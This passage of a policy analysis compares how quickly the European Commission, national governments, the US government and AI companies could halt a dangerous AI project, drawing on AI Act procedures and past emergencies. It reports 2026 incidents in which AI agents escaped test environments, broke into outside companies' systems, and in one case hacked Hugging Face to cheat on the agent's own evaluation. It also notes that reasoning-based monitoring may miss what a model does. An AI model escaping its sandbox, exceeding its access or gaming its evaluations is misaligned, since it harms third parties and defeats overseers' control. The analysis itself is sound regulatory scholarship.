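That deadline passed in mid-June. When Steptoe's lawyers later wrote about the case, nobody had publicly confirmed that access was back, so the time between the order taking effect and compliance is unknown. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or June 2029, whichever comes first, unless the court suspends or annuls it.

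The overlap between the two authorities could easily have slowed Europe's response. When the Commission opens an antitrust case, national authorities normally lose the power to pursue the same conduct under EU competition law. If the Commission had included Italy in its case on 4 December, the Italian authority would probably have had to drop its own case, in which it issued an order 18 days later. Because the Commission left Italy out, Meta faced two parallel cases, which companies dislike, but the faster Italian authority was able to finish.

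The Commission has been considering a quicker procedure, and in 2025 it consulted on options that included imposing interim measures without a full hearing (Paul Weiss, 2025). It planned to propose revising Regulation 1/2003 in the third quarter of 2026, and governments were expected to agree on the text in 2027 or later, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). Any reform would therefore come too late for an AI emergency in the next year or so.

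Competition law would be an odd way to stop a dangerous model, because it protects markets. In this case the Commission used it to give people access to more AI assistants. The case mainly shows how long the Commission takes when it treats an AI matter as urgent but still hears the company first. Italy's data protection authority took at most ten days to act against ChatGPT in 2023, but it did not hear OpenAI's side first.

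### 1,759 policy actions in the first months of Covid-19

Four cases cannot establish a general pattern. *Buying time for democracies* (Truchlewski, Schelkle and Ganderson, 2021) uses a much larger sample of 1,759 policy-related actions in the EU and its member states' response to Covid-19 between March and July 2020. These include claims, such as a prime minister's call for joint borrowing, and steps, such as the adoption of a law. The paper traces when each action happened, where it fell in the sequence and who it came from.

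This resembles policy process analysis, a method that appears in Wang, Bojar and colleagues (2023), *Emergency politics, mass sentiment and the EU during Covid*, which Truchlewski co-wrote. Researchers using it usually code each actor's moves one by one from press reports. Such data show the order of public events well but can miss officials' quiet preparation. A speech and a border closure also each count as one action, so the number of actions is a poor measure of how much anyone achieved.

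Truchlewski and colleagues found different patterns for health and for the economy. The health response involved urgent emergency measures, and national governments generally took the first of them. Italy locked down a group of northern towns on 21 February, before the dataset begins, and other countries followed in March. The EU has little power over public health, so Russack and Fenner's *Crisis decision-making* (2020) describes the member states as "firmly in the driver's seat" at first. *The institutional consequences of emergency politics at the national and European levels* (2023) similarly describes the states supplying many of the coercive powers while the EU coordinated.

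On the economy, the Commission acted early and governments took longer to agree. On 19 March it relaxed the rules on subsidies to companies. The next day it proposed suspending the EU's limits on budget deficits, and finance ministers agreed on 23 March. This let governments support their own businesses immediately while they argued about whether the EU should borrow jointly, which they settled only on 21 July. The Commission's quick action gave elected governments four months to negotiate, which is roughly what the authors mean by "buying time". They present this as evidence against the view that EU leaders routinely use crises to push decisions through without democratic debate.

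A temporary stop order could give governments time to decide what to do about one AI project while it was paused. They would have less time if other developers were close behind and kept going.

The ordinary legislative procedure can also be fast when almost nobody objects, as it was during the pandemic. Russack and Fenner report that some proposals took one month instead of the usual 18. The Commission proposed on 13 March 2020 to let airlines keep their airport slots without flying empty planes, and the law was adopted 17 days later, with the Parliament's approval. The 2022 energy regulations took about twice as long on average, even though they did not need the Parliament's approval. The institutions were working from home, so members of the Parliament printed their ballots, filled them in and emailed back scans. The Council could not hold formal meetings by video, so it temporarily dropped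 the requirement for unanimous consent to use a written procedure.

### Do states move first and Brussels follow?

*Pandemic Europe three years on* (Anghel, 2023) sums up the early response to Covid-19 under the heading "States first, the EU second and last". National governments acted first in the four pairs, and in banning RT. Latvia and Lithuania banned it in 2020, almost two years before the Council did.

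A member state often acts before Brussels partly because there are 27 governments and only one Commission, so the quickest government will often be faster than the Commission even if a typical one is slower. If each government had a 10% chance of acting within two days, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9^27, or about 94%. Real governments watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but the number of governments still makes it more likely that one will act early. The fact that a member state moved first therefore does not show that member states are generally faster.

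Brussels ranks higher when speed is measured by the date on which a rule covers the whole EU. EASA grounded the 737 MAX everywhere in Europe when several countries had yet to act. The Council's airspace ban extended the national closures to the whole EU within a day of the main wave. The Commission's June order was slow, but it was the first against Meta's terms to cover the whole EU. For a product that people can use from any member state, full coverage matters more than the first ban, because a customer or company can often go through a country that has not acted.

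Defenders of the EU can also reply that its later acts were often better than the national ones they replaced. The export scheme of March 2020 gave Germany a reason to drop its ban on sales to other member states, and the Meta order dealt with a fee that Italy's order had not prevented. *The COVID-19 pandemic and the European Union* is more favourable about the pandemic response than Anghel's heading suggests, concluding that the EU reacted "speedily and effectively" compared with earlier crises. The argument is strongest for protective equipment, where the national measures directly harmed other countries. It is weaker for Russian aircraft, because the national closures mostly had the same aim and the EU would have gained nothing if Poland had waited until Monday.

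Brussels moved first, or at least without waiting for national governments, on subsidies, deficit limits and aircraft parts. In each area, the EU already had the power to act, and national governments either could not act alone or had little reason to. EASA shows that an EU body can come close to national speed even where governments are free to act, if it has experts on duty and can issue an order without a vote. But legal power alone does not ensure speed, since the Commission had held the power to impose interim measures for decades and still took six months in the WhatsApp case.

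These cases exclude emergencies in which only Brussels or only national governments acted, and those in which every government waited for someone else to go first, as happened after the first 737 MAX crash.

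## The Commission's powers over AI models and their use in 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to have an AI model withdrawn from the European market. Less than two weeks earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic and Google later reported similar incidents. By 6 December the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the breaches, but it had not opened a formal case against either.

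The law might have allowed much faster action. In principle, the Commission can order a model off the market within a day or two of learning that it is dangerous. Its powers over a model that a company is still testing are less clear, and these incidents all happened during tests.

### From a first question to a recall

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which the member states and the Commission share enforcement. For general-purpose AI models, however, Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring*). One authority can therefore decide for all 27 countries without a vote by ministers. But if the Commission hesitates, national regulators cannot use these powers in its place and would need a different law, such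 as the privacy law Italy used against ChatGPT.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. The Commission has also recruited 60 independent experts for a scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, meaning those that come from the most capable models and could affect the whole EU. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) lists the four that the Commission has identified: biological attacks, loss of control of a model, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation.

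The table follows the Act as amended in July 2026.

| Step | Needed before a withdrawal? | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue with the provider | No | None |
| Information request (Article 91) | No | None, the Commission sets the deadline |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | No | None, but the AI Office must consult the AI Board first |
| Hearing the provider (Article 94) | Yes, unless the matter is too urgent | 10 working days |
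| Fine (Article 101) | No | 21 days for the provider to answer the Commission's findings |

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The only compulsory delay is that the Commission must first hear the provider. Article 94 takes this requirement from the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks, which lets an authority act without a hearing if health, safety or another public interest makes the measure urgent. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. In an emergency, the Commission could therefore request a withdrawal on the day it learned of the danger.

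A milder measure can take longer than a withdrawal. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, for example by adding a safeguard, only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, but a provider could still argue in court that the Commission acted disproportionately by banning a model without testing it.

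Evaluations could easily take weeks. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office has to consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, and may then ask for access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedures, removes some of the delay. The Commission can keep a standing list of outside experts or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also demand the same access as the provider's employees have, and can make the provider switch off any logging that would let its staff watch the tests.

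Under Article 101, a provider that ignores a request made under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing the fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The draft rules had allowed only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file, and disputes over confidential documents could add weeks. A company that ignored a request could probably keep selling its model for months before it had to pay a fine.

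Under the implementing regulation, time limits start running on the next working day. If the Commission sent a provider a question on a Friday evening and allowed 24 hours for an answer, the 24 hours would apparently begin on Monday. Officials could avoid this delay by making a stop order effective on receipt.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This approach suits minor problems, such as a badly completed form. In an emergency, a senior official would have to decide to skip the dialogue, and that decision could take time.

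### Interim measures

The fastest route is Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August. It allows the Commission to order interim measures against a model's provider, such as keeping the model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider seems at first sight to have broken the Act.

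Article 5(3) does not require an evaluation, consultation of the AI Board or minimum notice. It does not mention a hearing either, but EU law generally gives companies a right to be heard before an authority acts against them, so the Commission would probably offer at least a very short one. If officials already had their evidence, they could adopt the order and notify the company within a day or two. The Commission took 187 days to act against Meta under competition law, which requires formal charges and a hearing.

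The requirement of an infringement should seldom prevent the Commission from acting against a very dangerous model on the market. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a provider selling a model that can disable hospitals has probably breached that duty.

Article 5(3) sets no expiry date for interim measures, and Article 101 does not list ignoring one as grounds for a fine. The Commission could instead fine the provider for the underlying infringement, or send an Article 93 request along with the order so that the provider would risk a fine if it did not comply.

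#### Can an implementing regulation create this power?

The Commission may have given itself a power that the AI Act does not contain. The regulation is an implementing act, so it needs a basis in the AI Act. It cites Article 92(6), which concerns arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which concerns "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. Taking a model off the market is neither an evaluation nor a fine, and it does little to safeguard the company. Article 5(3) of the regulation also applies before the fine proceedings open. The regulation's preamble explains the rules on access, experts, fines and hearings, but does not mention interim measures.

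The legislators wrote interim measures into the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act in 2022, two years before they adopted the AI Act, so they knew how to grant such a power. The Court of Justice has also been strict about new coercive powers. In 2012 it annulled EU rules on sea border patrols because they gave border guards powers over people that only the legislature could grant.

The 1980 *Camera Care* case is a good precedent for the other side. The Court held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Commission's power to end an infringement would have been of little use if the damage was complete before the final decision. The same reasoning fits the AI Act, since Article 93 already lets the Commission have a model withdrawn and Article 94 already lets it skip the hearing. The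 exception in Article 94 also uses much the same wording as Article 5(3). On this reading, Article 5(3) only describes an urgent use of a power the Commission already has.

Governments had plenty of opportunity to object to the clause. It was already in the draft that the Commission opened for comment in March, according to dig.watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The committee of national representatives approved the final text, but its approval would matter little in court because a committee cannot expand a law.

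A court would probably be more lenient if the interim order stayed close to Article 93, for example by keeping one model off the market for a few weeks. An order to stop training a model would go further than Article 93(1)(c), which covers only restricting sales, withdrawal and recall, so it would depend much more on Article 5(3).

The doubt need not delay an order, but a judge might suspend the order, as happened in the IMS Health case. A careful official could use Article 93 with the urgency exception, which is about as fast, and cite Article 5(3) as a second basis. The Commission's lawyers could make this choice before any emergency.

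### Withdrawing the app instead of the model

The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office another way to act. *Article 75* makes the Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, it has the powers of a national product safety regulator over these systems. Its officials can enter the company's EU premises and seal them for the length of an inspection. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help and can call the police. The Act itself grants these powers, so the doubt about Article 5(3) does not apply to them.

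The AI Office must notify the national authorities before restricting such a system, but it does not have to wait for their reply. An inspection may need permission from a national judge, who must promptly check that it is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether it is necessary.

The procedure is much slower when a national authority spots the problem. The authority has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. In an emergency the two would presumably talk by telephone, but the national authority could not force a quicker decision.

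Withdrawing ChatGPT would also leave the underlying model available to every company that builds products on it. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until 2027 or 2028, so for now the AI Office has fewer rules to enforce against apps than against models.

### Does the Act cover models still in training or testing?

The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had already argued that the AI Act's existing rules cover AI agents (Axios, *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026).

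Parts of the Act support the Commission. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Companies must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model they are developing will be among the most advanced. Such early notice would serve little purpose if the Act did not apply to a model before its release.

Other parts of the Act suggest that these powers may not cover models before release. The Act's scope depends on "placing on the market" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and Article 2(8) contains an exemption for research and testing. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts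 disagree about how far the AI Office can use its powers against a model before its release. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could now evaluate models before release, but this was closer to the Commission's reading than to settled law.

Under a compromise between the two readings, the Act might require a company to manage risks during development but let the Commission enforce that duty only once the model is on the market. The Commission could then fine a company for managing risks poorly during training, but it could not stop the training while it was under way, even though an emergency would require that.

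The exemption may matter less for the summer incidents than the debate suggests. One of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship, which The Next Web described as already competing on a public leaderboard. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, it would be odd to treat further tests of it as pre-release activity. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A company that releases one version would therefore have trouble arguing that the next is exempt, unless it trained that version from scratch.

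The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial outside the laboratory. A model that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world, but OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on another company's servers. This weakens the argument that the incident falls outside the exemption.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers had questioned this in October because both incidents happened during testing.

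Even if the Commission is right about the life cycle, its powers are poorly suited to stopping a training run. It cannot recall a model that is not on the market. It could demand a pause to reduce a systemic risk, but it would have to evaluate the model first. It could also order a pause as an interim measure, but it would then have to win two legal arguments, one about unreleased models and one about Article 5(3). Either route would be slower and riskier than ordering a company to stop selling a model.

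Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that one practical problem is that a provider can reply that it has fixed the fault, or that it has shut down the model and now uses another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company solves its safety problems. Such an order could cover all of a company's tests, so the company could not avoid it by switching models.

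### The summer breaches and the Commission's response

In May 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. In July an OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on its own evaluation. Also during testing, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 18 September Google said a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies.

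#### How the Commission found out

The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice for these models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives providers five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

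The Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit the required report on the RubyGems incident. After the Hugging Face breach, Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." Benifei is a member of the Parliament, so the AI Office may have had other information. But if the RubyGems report had arrived in May, about two months before the Hugging Face breach, the Commission would have known by then that OpenAI's test environments could leak.

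The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for its silence, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August. Fines are also of limited use against late reports, because a company may need several days to discover that it has lost control of an agent.

#### Four months without a stop order

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the powers began |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 0 |
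| Late August | It sends its first formal information requests | About 25 |
| 16 September | Ursula von der Leyen announces talks with AI companies on pacing | 45 |
| 9 October | The scientific panel meets about loss of control | 68 |
| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches | 73 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal cases may open in December or January | 124 |

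The August requests went to more than 30 providers, by Agence Europe's count, and covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that one question was whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

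In September the Commission drew attention to its power to have models recalled, but did not use it. Von der Leyen offered to bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the idea. Asked about Amodei's proposal, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The Act does let the EU enforce companies' duties, at least on the Commission's reading, but it contains no clear power to order a pause.

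OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their breaches. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Stanciuc dates the requests to October, roughly ten to twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The Office asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, which officials evidently still did not know.

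The replies had arrived by early December, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing them. The clock from awareness to decision had run for about 19 weeks without a stop order, and the last two of the four clocks had not started.

### Was an emergency order needed?

Critics blame a lack of staff. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in late July, according to The Next Web. Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a parliamentary answer, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She said the AI Office had more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. By either count, a few dozen people supervise all the leading AI companies. In May, five members of the Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks.

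The AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now demand access and fine providers that refuse, but it still needs people who can test the models. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* acknowledges that AI can produce working cyberattacks in minutes or hours. The Commission aims to have extra evaluation capacity in 2027.

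The Commission can reasonably argue that none of these incidents called for an emergency order. The companies disclosed the breaches after the attacks had ended. The agents had escaped from internal tests, so withdrawing the companies' products from European customers would not have made the test environments safer. The US government had taken Claude Fable 5 offline in June, but Washington responded to the Hugging Face breach within days with a bill in Congress that would require developers to be able to shut down their models.

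That defence is convincing for July, when the Commission did not yet have its powers. It weakened as more companies reported similar breaches, because another could have happened at any time. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI said of the Hugging Face incident, "We got lucky this time." In August, the Commission could have asked all the leading developers to show that their test environments were secure, and to suspend the riskiest tests voluntarily until they had. It did ask about security that month, but its known requests did not include a suspension.

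The wait until October is better explained by the Commission's usual practice of trying dialogue first than by a lack of staff. Evaluating a model takes many experts, but a few officials can write two letters, and the Commission had written to more than 30 providers in August. The 19 weeks therefore mainly show how the Commission works when it does not think it is facing an emergency. They are weak evidence of how fast it could act if officials believed a model was about to cause serious harm, because officials never tried to act that fast in 2026.

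If the Commission opens formal cases in December or January, it may no longer be able to use interim measures, its fastest tool, in those cases. Article 5(3) allows them "before opening proceedings", which, read literally, rules them out afterwards. If OpenAI or Anthropic had another breach while the cases were open, officials would then have to rely on Article 93.

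## Who would move first to stop an AI project

The company running a dangerous AI project could switch it off within minutes, before any official had heard of the problem. If the company refused, the government of the country where the computers are would probably be the first authority able to stop the project. The Commission would be better placed to take a model off the whole European market. If the model were American, the US government could do more than either the Commission or the host country.

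The first mover is whoever first orders or begins a stop. That may not be the first effective mover, which is whoever first makes the dangerous activity cease. In 2023, for example, Italy got ChatGPT blocked within days, but the model kept running everywhere else.

### The case for the host government

The argument for the host government, meaning that of the country where the computers are, has four premises:

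1. Its police can enter the data centre, its courts can issue a warrant, and it can have the power cut off.
2. Its order would bind the company the same day.
3. It would learn of the danger in time.
4. It would be willing to act.

If all four hold, no other European authority could stop the computers sooner.

Physical action would clearly fall to national authorities, because no EU institution has its own police or power grid. Cutting the power might not stop the computers quickly, since data centres have batteries and diesel generators that can often keep them running for a day or more. Police would probably have to go inside with engineers who know which machines to switch off, especially if a hospital or bank rents space in the same building.

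The model might also be gone before they arrive, because a trained model is a set of large files. The Next Web reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At half a byte per parameter, the model would take up about 1.4 terabytes, and someone could send it abroad over a ten-gigabit connection in about 20 minutes.

A same-day order is realistic if a minister or the police already have a suitable power. Italy's government can also write a new law overnight, but not every government can. Germany's has no general power to issue decree-laws, although state police laws let officers act against a concrete danger. A model that is hacking hospitals would clearly qualify, but a training run that has harmed nobody might not.

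Whether the government would know in time depends on where the trouble starts. Under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers must warn national authorities within 24 hours of noticing a significant incident. A government could therefore easily hear of an attack on its hospitals before Brussels did. It is much less likely to hear about a problem inside an AI lab, because providers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities only "as appropriate".

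Even the lab's own managers may not hear about a safety problem at once. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI was introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally. A small state that receives a warning might also lack the experts to judge it. It could ask the AI Office or a larger neighbour for help, but that could easily take a day or two.

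Governments' willingness to act is just as doubtful. A government that has spent years attracting data centres would not want to be the first to raid one. It might also fear US retaliation. After the EU fined Google €1 billion in July 2026 under its rules for large online platforms, President Donald Trump threatened a "substantial" tariff, according to a CNBC report that Webull cites. If the developer is European, the government may want to protect it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most capable models in the draft AI Act, partly to protect companies like France's Mistral.

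A reluctant host government is a serious obstacle to stopping an AI project before it causes visible harm. One willing government out of the EU's 27 is enough for a first order against a service sold across Europe, but if the danger is in a single data centre, the 26 governments outside the host country have no police there. A disaster at home would quickly change the host government's position, since voters would blame it for leaving the computers running.

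Suppose, as a rough guess, that the host government has a 50% chance of learning about the danger in time and, independently, a 50% chance of being willing to act. It would then act in time in about a quarter of cases, however good its legal powers.

### The case for Brussels

The argument for the Commission also has four premises:

1. Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act against general-purpose AI models.
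2. It would hear of serious incidents, because companies have to report them to the AI Office.
3. One order would cover all 27 countries.
4. Companies would obey it.

The Commission's exclusive power saves the time that 27 national regulators would spend coordinating. But it also gives them a reason to wait for the Commission, which mostly asked questions in 2026. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called Europe's response to the first autonomous intrusion "silence", according to Tech Policy Press. Around the time the Commission's powers began, think tanks, members of the Parliament and dozens of AI experts sent the AI Office an open letter asking it to use those powers as soon as concerns arise.

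*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when the Commission publicly raised the possibility of a recall in September, it would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. A recall could apply only to those versions.

The AI Office should hear about most serious incidents before national governments do, but only if companies report them. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. The Office also needs people to read the reports. In July it was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026).

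The Commission's main advantage is that it can issue a single order for the whole EU. This works best when customers can use a model only through the developer's servers, since the developer can cut them all off. An order would do much less to stop a downloadable model such as Kimi K3, because existing copies would keep working. National officials, not the Commission, would search for those copies, and they could check hosting companies rather than millions of laptops because a model that size needs expensive servers.

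A company that wants European customers would probably obey an order to stop, since refusing would risk a large fine and the loss of a rich market. The Next Web reports that providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, but the representative deals with regulators and probably could not switch off computers in Texas.

The threat of losing European customers is weakest when it is most needed, because a company that believed its next model was about to outclass every competitor might accept a year without European sales. If the company was training that model in Europe, the Commission would need the host government to enforce an order, and that government might side with the company.

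### How Poland ignored an order to halt a coal mine

Something similar happened at Turów, an open-cast lignite mine in Poland near the Czech and German borders. The mine supplies a 1.5-gigawatt power plant, according to Enerdata, and both belong to a state-owned company. In March 2020 Poland extended the mining permit to 2026 without an environmental impact assessment. The Czech Republic feared the mine was draining its groundwater, so it took the matter to the Commission on 30 September 2020 and sued Poland in the EU's Court of Justice on 26 February 2021.

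On 21 May the Court's vice-president, Rosario Silva de Lapuerta, ordered Poland to stop mining immediately while the case continued. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Poland must immediately cease lignite extraction activities in the Turów mine* (2021), Poland had argued that a halt would force the power plant to close for good, endanger the electricity supply and destroy jobs. The judge found that Poland had not proved the first two claims, and that money could make up for lost jobs but not for lost groundwater.

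Poland kept mining. According to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Polish officials repeatedly said they did not intend to comply. On 7 June the Czech government asked the Court to impose a fine.

| Date | What happened | Days since the halt order |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2021 | The Court orders an immediate halt, 84 days after the lawsuit | 0 |
| 7 June 2021 | The Czech Republic asks for a fine | 17 |
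| 20 September 2021 | The Court fines Poland €500,000 a day | 122 |
| 3 February 2022 | The two governments settle, and the fine stops the next day | 258 |
| 22 January 2026 | Poland loses its last appeal over the fine | 1,707 |

Poland did not pay the fine either. The Commission deducted about €68.5 million, or 137 days' worth, from EU money due to Poland (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court maintains Poland's obligation to pay the daily penalty*, 2024). Poland argued that the settlement had cancelled the debt retroactively, but the Court of Justice rejected that argument in a final ruling (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s appeal*, 2026).

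The EU eventually collected the fine, but the order never stopped the mine. The fine was also relatively small. At full output the plant would produce 36,000 megawatt-hours a day, so the daily fine of €500,000 came to about €14 per megawatt-hour, far below the market price of electricity at the time. A government that thought an AI project would be worth billions to its economy could also decide to continue despite a fine of that size, though the Court could set a much higher one.

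Poland has defied other orders besides Turów. Courthouse News' *Poland must pay fine in rule of law dispute, EU court orders* (2025) reports that the EU withheld a further €320 million because a previous Polish government had disobeyed orders about its judges. But threatening a fine sometimes works. In 2017 the Court ordered Poland to stop logging in the Białowieża forest, and Poland continued at first. In November, about four months after the order, the Court threatened a fine of at least €100,000 a day, and Poland then largely stopped.

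The Commission could issue an order to an AI company much sooner than 84 days after learning of a danger, and a private company has more to fear from the EU than a government does. Turów is the better comparison if the host government owns the project, pays for it or regards it as vital. In that case, the police who would have to enforce the order would answer to the government that opposed it.

### The company and Washington

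A company can move faster than any of these authorities if it wants to. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced automated monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or test (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

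These times count only from when the monitoring detects a problem. The monitoring relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is doing. Managers also have a reason to explain an alarm away, because a pause costs money and lets competitors catch up. OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" if a model reaches its highest risk level without adequate safeguards, but Fortune (2026) describes the framework containing this promise as voluntary.

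Companies sometimes pause their own AI projects despite the setback. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI chose the length and scope of the pause, and a government would probably want a say in both.

The US government has the most power over American labs, as it showed in June when it had Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taken offline. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business, which offered the models to its customers, to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). The US government may also learn of new dangers sooner than Europe, because a voluntary scheme lets it examine powerful models before their release (HSF Kramer, 2026).

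The June order ended access to Mythos even for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). A few early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version.

A European order would have no such effect in the United States, because companies can block customers by country far more easily than by nationality. OpenAI blocked users in Italy in 2023, and a lab that received an EU order could likewise cut off Europe and carry on elsewhere. When Ursula von der Leyen proposed talks on pacing AI, some members of the European Parliament noted that most of the leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

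### Three hypothetical cases

The times in the tables below are rough estimates. They are based on past emergencies where there is a good comparison, and are otherwise guesses. Each row assumes that the actor takes the danger seriously.

#### A European company's training run in one data centre

Suppose a European company is training a model in its own data centre, and the model tries to copy itself to an outside server. The company has monitoring as good as OpenAI's.

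| Actor | Event to awareness | Awareness to decision | Decision to legal force | Legal force to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Under 1 hour | Under 1 hour | No order needed | Minutes |
| Host government | 1 day to several weeks | 1–3 days | Same day | Hours to 1 day |
| Commission | 1 day to several weeks | 1–3 weeks | On receipt | Minutes if the company agrees, otherwise up to the host government |

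The company would probably be the first to try to stop the run and the first to succeed. If its managers decided to continue, the host government would be the first to do both. The government could stop the run about two to five days after the attempted copying if someone warned it within a day.

The warning would most likely come from an employee, who might not contact the host government at all. The AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025, so it could easily hear first. Its best move would be to telephone the host government immediately, because that government could act fastest, and argue about its own powers over unreleased models later.

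If the host government backed the project, the outcome could resemble Turów. The Commission could issue an order and the Court could impose fines, but neither could force the police to enter the site. The US government might have more influence, since the company would probably be using American chips and want more of them. But if the US refused to sell it new chips, the company could still use the ones it already had.

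#### An American lab's model on sale in Europe

In the second case, criminals use an American company's newest model to break into European hospitals. The company runs the model on servers in the United States.

| Actor | Event to awareness | Awareness to decision | Decision to legal force | Legal force to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Hours to 1 week | Hours to several days | No order needed | Under 5 hours |
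| US government | 1 day to 1 week | 1 day to several weeks | On receipt | Under 5 hours |
| Fastest national authority in the EU | 1–3 days | 2–10 days | Same day | About 1 day, in one country |
| Commission | 1 day to 1 week | 2 days to several months | On receipt | 1–5 days, in the whole EU |

The company can best see what the criminals are doing, because every request goes through its servers. It would probably move first by closing their accounts, which might be enough. If the criminals kept opening new ones, the company would have to decide whether to withdraw the model from everyone, and it might well argue that the danger was not serious enough to justify this.

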